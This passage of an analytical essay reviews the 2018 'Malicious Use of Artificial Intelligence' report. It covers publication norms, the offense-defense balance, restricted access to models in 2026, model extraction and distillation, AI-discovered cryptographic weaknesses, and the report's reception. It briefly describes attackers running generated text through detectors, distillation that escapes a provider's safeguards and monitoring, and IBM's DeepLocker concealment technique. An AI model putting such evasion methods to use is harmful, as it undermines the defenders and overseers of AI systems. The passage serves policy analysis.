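Others tried to make risk assessment routine. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to state the possible harms and benefits of their work. A year later the organisers replaced the separate statement with questions in a checklist. The Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, began a project on publication norms with OpenAI in 2019 and issued voluntary recommendations in 2021. By 2023 it was writing guidance on how companies should release large models. Conference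 rules have limited force because authors have usually finished the research, and often put it online, by the time they submit it.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The release of GPT-2 did not settle when publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and could not have obtained it otherwise. The attackers who gain most are therefore those of middling ability, who can apply a discovery but could not have made it. Defenders benefit if they learn something new, if a solution exists, and if they can spread that solution with reasonable effort and expense.

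Disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders, since a fix is quick to write and distribute. But when a researcher revealed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace every lock in the system. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a bunker to withstand it.

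Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI is often more like the locks than the software because people are harder to protect than computers, as the 2018 report had also argued. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This complicates the 2018 report's third recommendation, which named computer security as a field to learn from. That field's custom of disclosing a flaw after a short delay depends on flaws being easy to fix. One of the Brown students had cited the custom in arguing against OpenAI, pointing out that security researchers often wait only about a month.

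Supporters of openness replied that serious attackers would build the technology anyway, and that defenders needed it too. Richard Socher of Salesforce at first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help detect fake news.

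Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that some governments don't need published research, but less capable attackers do, and there are many more of them. They also noted that an attacker can run texts through a detector and send only the ones it misses. The Grover team found that these texts were harder to detect, unless the detector had been trained on many such texts.

Another common argument for publishing is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right as a professional norm but less convincing for a single laboratory. If five others are about to publish, withholding the result deprives defenders of some knowledge and barely delays attackers. To address this problem, Solaiman and colleagues urged laboratories to tell one another more about unpublished work.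 Shevlane and Dafoe considered only security, but openness has other benefits, such as letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing, and these may justify publishing a result that helps attackers somewhat.

### Access to models in 2026

By late 2026, leading American developers had combined central access with restricted sharing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable is available to the public with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI initially limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

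These restrictions can loosen quickly. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first gave only a handful of organisations access to a model of this class because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released a public version with new safeguards less than three months later. Safeguards also block honest users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, a change to the biology safeguards of Fable 5, an earlier version, substantially reduced such false alarms.

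*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warned that central access might leak capabilities through model extraction, which in the strict sense means recovering a model's parameters from its answers. A simple model that multiplies each of *d* inputs by a weight and adds a constant has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, so *d* + 1 well-chosen questions give enough equations to find them all. Large language models are far harder to copy this way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than 20 dollars, but not the other layers.

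Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The new model has its own parameters and imitates the original only roughly, but it is not subject to the original provider's rules, monitoring or prices. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said the US government saw it as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

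The warning was sound, although nobody has publicly shown how much capability leaked. The report did not specify which kind of extraction it meant, but the paper it cited, by Osbert Bastani and colleagues, describes copying a model's behaviour into a simpler model to explain it, which is closer to distillation. Distillation probably transfers general skill more easily than the specific help that safeguards block, because a model's refusals contain no attacks to learn from. But general programming skill is useful for hacking too. The provider's motives are also mixed, because the same restrictions protect its revenue.

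Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have to rely on precautions they take before release. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters it published in November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Users can train a downloaded model further, and may be able to restore some of what Moonshot took out.

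### The cryptography findings

Research results pose a different problem from models, because a reader can use a mathematical idea without access to the system that found it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal, because the world was still choosing and testing standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

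Later findings did concern cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies had found weaknesses, reported them to the US government and restricted access to the details. The companies did not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected.

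Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis supports this choice. A solution exists, but adoption is slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027. Defenders can start that work knowing only that the old methods are weak, while an attacker needs the details.

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had gone further and asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing discovery, because nobody can assume that mathematical ideas will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Both companies cited her argument with approval.

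In the 2018 report's figure, their brief statement would count as a vague description of an achievement, the most closed form of publication. But rival researchers now know from it that these weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, and Howard had argued during the GPT-2 dispute that the hard part of a technical advance is usually showing that it is possible.

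## How the press, critics and governments received it

Journalists covered the report within days of its release in February 2018, but they disagreed about what was newsworthy. In the Wired article *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, Simonite (2018) directed the warning at the people who build AI. He wrote that they had become the most prized workers in technology and now had to face the moral burdens of their work. He called the list of malicious uses "sometimes lurid", citing the robot assassin and automated phishing as examples.

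Motherboard, Vice's technology site, had broken the story of deepfakes, whose makers had adapted a free machine-learning library from Google. Its coverage of the report therefore began with the recommendation that researchers take dual use seriously, and asked who should have access to such tools. Motherboard also explained the proposals on openness, which Fortune left out and Gizmodo dismissed with "good luck with that".

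Gizmodo and Fortune concentrated on the threats. Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* predicted that people would ignore the warnings until AI harmed them personally. Fortune's headline, *4 Things Everyone Should Fear About Artificial Intelligence and the Future*, was more alarming than the article, in which Vanian wrote that the authors weren't worried about robots taking over the world and didn't want to put anyone off AI. The four things were phishing, automated extortion, propaganda and weapons. He left out state surveillance, which became the best documented of the report's threats over the next five years.

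Some of the exaggeration started with the authors' own institutions. The University of Cambridge announced forecasts of rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse "during the next decade", and wrote of a "clear and present danger". The report's horizon was five years, and its authors had not meant their scenarios as firm forecasts. Gizmodo wrote of the next five to ten years, as did David Hulme in *Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the magazine Vision. Hulme attributed the five-to-ten-year range to the report, but it came from Ó hÉigeartaigh's statement in Cambridge's announcement.

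The difference between five and ten years affects how accurate the report's predictions look, because the faked video call at Arup and the largely automated break-ins of 2025 and 2026 came within ten years of publication but not within five.

Motherboard also wrote that 26 leading AI researchers had met in Oxford to discuss "superhuman" AI, but ten of the authors were not on the list of participants, and several worked on policy or law. The word "superhuman" probably came from Brundage's statement in Cambridge's announcement, but he also mentioned AI that performs worse than a person and is dangerous because it scales so easily. Automated phishing needs only this weaker kind. Gizmodo listed five recommendations, but the report has four. The extra one, on ethical frameworks, resembles a topic the report proposed for further research.

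The Electronic Frontier Foundation took part because it was worried about how AI would interact with insecure computers. It argued that computers are too insecure to be a good platform for important machine-learning systems, and that AI might also affect computer security. In a story in the report, a character named Jackie controls a supposedly hack-proof security robot, which is only as safe as the computer she uses to operate it.

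### What the critics objected to

Jon Collins of GigaOm, a technology research firm, complained in *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018) that the authors had ignored the nature of risk. Security professionals define risk as probability multiplied by impact, he wrote, but Brundage and colleagues called one danger after another "plausible" with little further definition. Without estimates of probability and impact, readers can't tell which danger to deal with first.

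One reply is that there was very little data to estimate from. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attack A has a 50% chance of happening in a given year and would cost 10 million dollars, while attack B has a 0.1% chance and would cost 10 billion. The expected losses are 5 million dollars for A and 10 million for B, so B should take priority. But if the true chance of B is 0.01%, its expected loss is 1 million dollars and the order reverses. Nobody in 2018 could have told whether an attack that had never happened had a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance.

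That reply works for rare disasters but not for common crimes. The report cited success rates for phishing, so it could have included a rough estimate of the damage. The workshop participants, who voted on countermeasures, could also have voted on threats. Specialists at a later workshop at University College London ranked about twenty AI-enabled crimes by how much they should worry people. Collins was right that the report needed something similar.

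Collins's other complaints were weaker. He counted 38 pages on what could go wrong, 15 on preventing it and 33 on "the people and materials referenced". But those 33 pages include the long appendix of research questions, which is mostly about possible countermeasures. If the appendix is counted as prevention, remedies get almost as much space as threats. He also suspected that the report was a bid for money, since by his count three of the four recommendations would give AI-related research more priority. None of them is a request for funding, and one is that researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, though the appendix does amount to a case for more research.

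Kenan Malik (2018) made a more political objection in *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Observer, The Guardian's Sunday sister paper. He preferred the report to the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which he compared to belief in the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. But he thought the new threats were mostly sharper forms of old ones. Photoshop, he argued, had existed for 30 years and had made people more sceptical of pictures. He argued that fake news spread for social reasons, because people accept stories that fit their view of the world, and that terrorists had recently done more by driving cars into crowds than with advanced technology.

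Events have mostly supported him on election fakes and on terrorists' use of AI. His argument about the cleaning robot is less convincing. He wrote that if a robot can blow up beside a minister, so can a human being, and that the real problem is a ministry that doesn't check for explosives. Better checks would stop both, but a human bomber has to be there and will probably die, while the robot's buyer can stay far away.

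Malik worried mainly about the remedies. He thought frightened people might accept more state surveillance, or agree that only a few individuals and institutions should see certain research findings, and he asked whether that might be a dystopia too. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had partly anticipated this concern by warning about state surveillance and needless secrecy.

These caveats don't fully answer Malik, because governments and companies can adopt a proposal without its caveats. The software the report suggested for helping police uncover plots is also hard to distinguish from the system that flagged Avinash in the report's own story. But Malik didn't say how a researcher should handle publication of a finding that really is dangerous. Collins welcomed the passages that troubled Malik. He thought it important that an organisation as committed to openness as the Electronic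 Frontier Foundation had admitted that publishing everything has drawbacks.

Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the web security company High-Tech Bridge, told Gizmodo that the report overstated the danger. He said criminals already used simple machine learning but succeeded because organisations neglected basic security. He thought that developing AI cost more than criminals could usually afford, and he expected no substantial new risk online for at least five years. That prediction held up fairly well, since publicly documented attacks using AI were still rare in early 2023. His reasoning about cost was wrong, because criminals could wait for others to develop the technology, as the report had predicted, and by 2026 it was cheap to use.

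A reader who commented on Malik's website worried less about malice than about unintended consequences and the concentration of power. The reader thought Facebook's algorithms had shut people into ideological bubbles, but doubted that anyone had designed them to do so. A comment piece in The Guardian (2018) also raised concerns about corporate power, suggesting that talk of the distant future distracted people from the AI that a handful of companies already controlled. It still welcomed the report for filling "a serious gap", because public discussion had covered the hype and the accidental harms but neglected what malicious people might do with the same tools.

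"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" deliberately left such harms to other work. That is a reasonable limit for one report, but it makes the report less satisfactory as a guide for governments, which have to divide their attention among all these problems.

Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hulme that the authors had initially feared accusations of scaremongering, but that the reaction had been "very positive". He mentioned invitations to speak, plans for further workshops and a meeting with United Nations experts. Invitations are a biased sample of opinion, because people who think a report is overblown are less likely to invite its authors to speak.

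### Parliament and the police

Another co-author, Haydn Belfield, made larger claims about the report's influence. In *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?*, he wrote that the authors had since advised several governments, companies and civil society groups on the report's recommendations, and that a House of Lords committee had "featured" it in a major report on AI.

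The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee published *AI in the UK* on 16 April 2018. Its section on criminal misuse shows little sign of the report's influence. The section cites written evidence on automated spear phishing from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but not the report itself, and the committee was already hearing witnesses in December 2017, before the report came out. Some of the institutions behind the report therefore influenced the committee directly. The committee also cited the Black Hat survey, but wrote that most respondents believed hackers were already using machine learning, whereas the report said they expected it within a year.

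Researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told the committee that about 1% of AI research, on applications with a high risk of misuse, should stay unpublished, which is a firmer position than the report takes. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, preferred guidelines to fixed rules. He pointed out that 3D printing can produce illegal guns but has also led to major medical advances.

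The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee recommended that universities and research councils refuse to fund AI research unless applicants explained how their work might be misused and how they would prevent it. The committee's recommendation is more specific than any of the four in the 2018 report, since the committee stated who should act and what would happen to researchers who didn't comply.

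The UK Government replied in June 2018 with *AI in the UK*. UK Research and Innovation, which distributes public research money, agreed with the recommendation but announced no new requirement. Its reviewers already considered ethical issues, and it expected them to treat AI the same way. The committee had also been surprised that the government's interim cyber security strategy mentioned AI's opportunities but not its risks. The government promised to consider both in the final version. Its replies on misuse do not mention *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

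Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) records a speech of 19 November in which the astronomer Martin Rees, Lord Rees, named the report and summarised its three domains. He expected AI to make the contest between cybercriminals and defenders more expensive. Rees was hardly an independent reader, since he had co-founded the Cambridge centre where Avin worked, and he told the House that his colleagues had contributed to the report. He asked the minister whether the earnings of robots could pay for more carers, rather than asking about the report.

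Two years later, the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency Europol published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. It warns of "digital, physical, and political threats", the 2018 report's three domains in the same order. It also separates criminals who use AI from criminals who attack other people's AI systems, as Brundage and colleagues had done. The similarities suggest that the report influenced the study but don't prove it.

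In their study, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol separated uses for which they had documented cases or research from speculative ones, an improvement on the report that Collins might have liked. They concluded that AI-assisted malware was at an early stage and that most examples came from researchers. One was DeepLocker, an IBM demonstration that hides an attack inside encrypted code. A neural network checks features of the computer it is running on, such as its location and software, and produces the decryption key only on the intended victim's machine. Analysts who examine the program elsewhere can't easily find out what it does or whom it targets.

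The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, also uses "malicious use" as one of its main categories of risk, but the phrase is too common to show whether they took it from the 2018 report.

Belfield listed several other developments he found promising. They included a call from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, for peer reviewers to consider the impact of research, and the controversy over Project Maven, Google's work on AI for the US military. He did not claim the report had caused them. He also listed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, which has the clearest connection to the report because some of the same people were involved in both.
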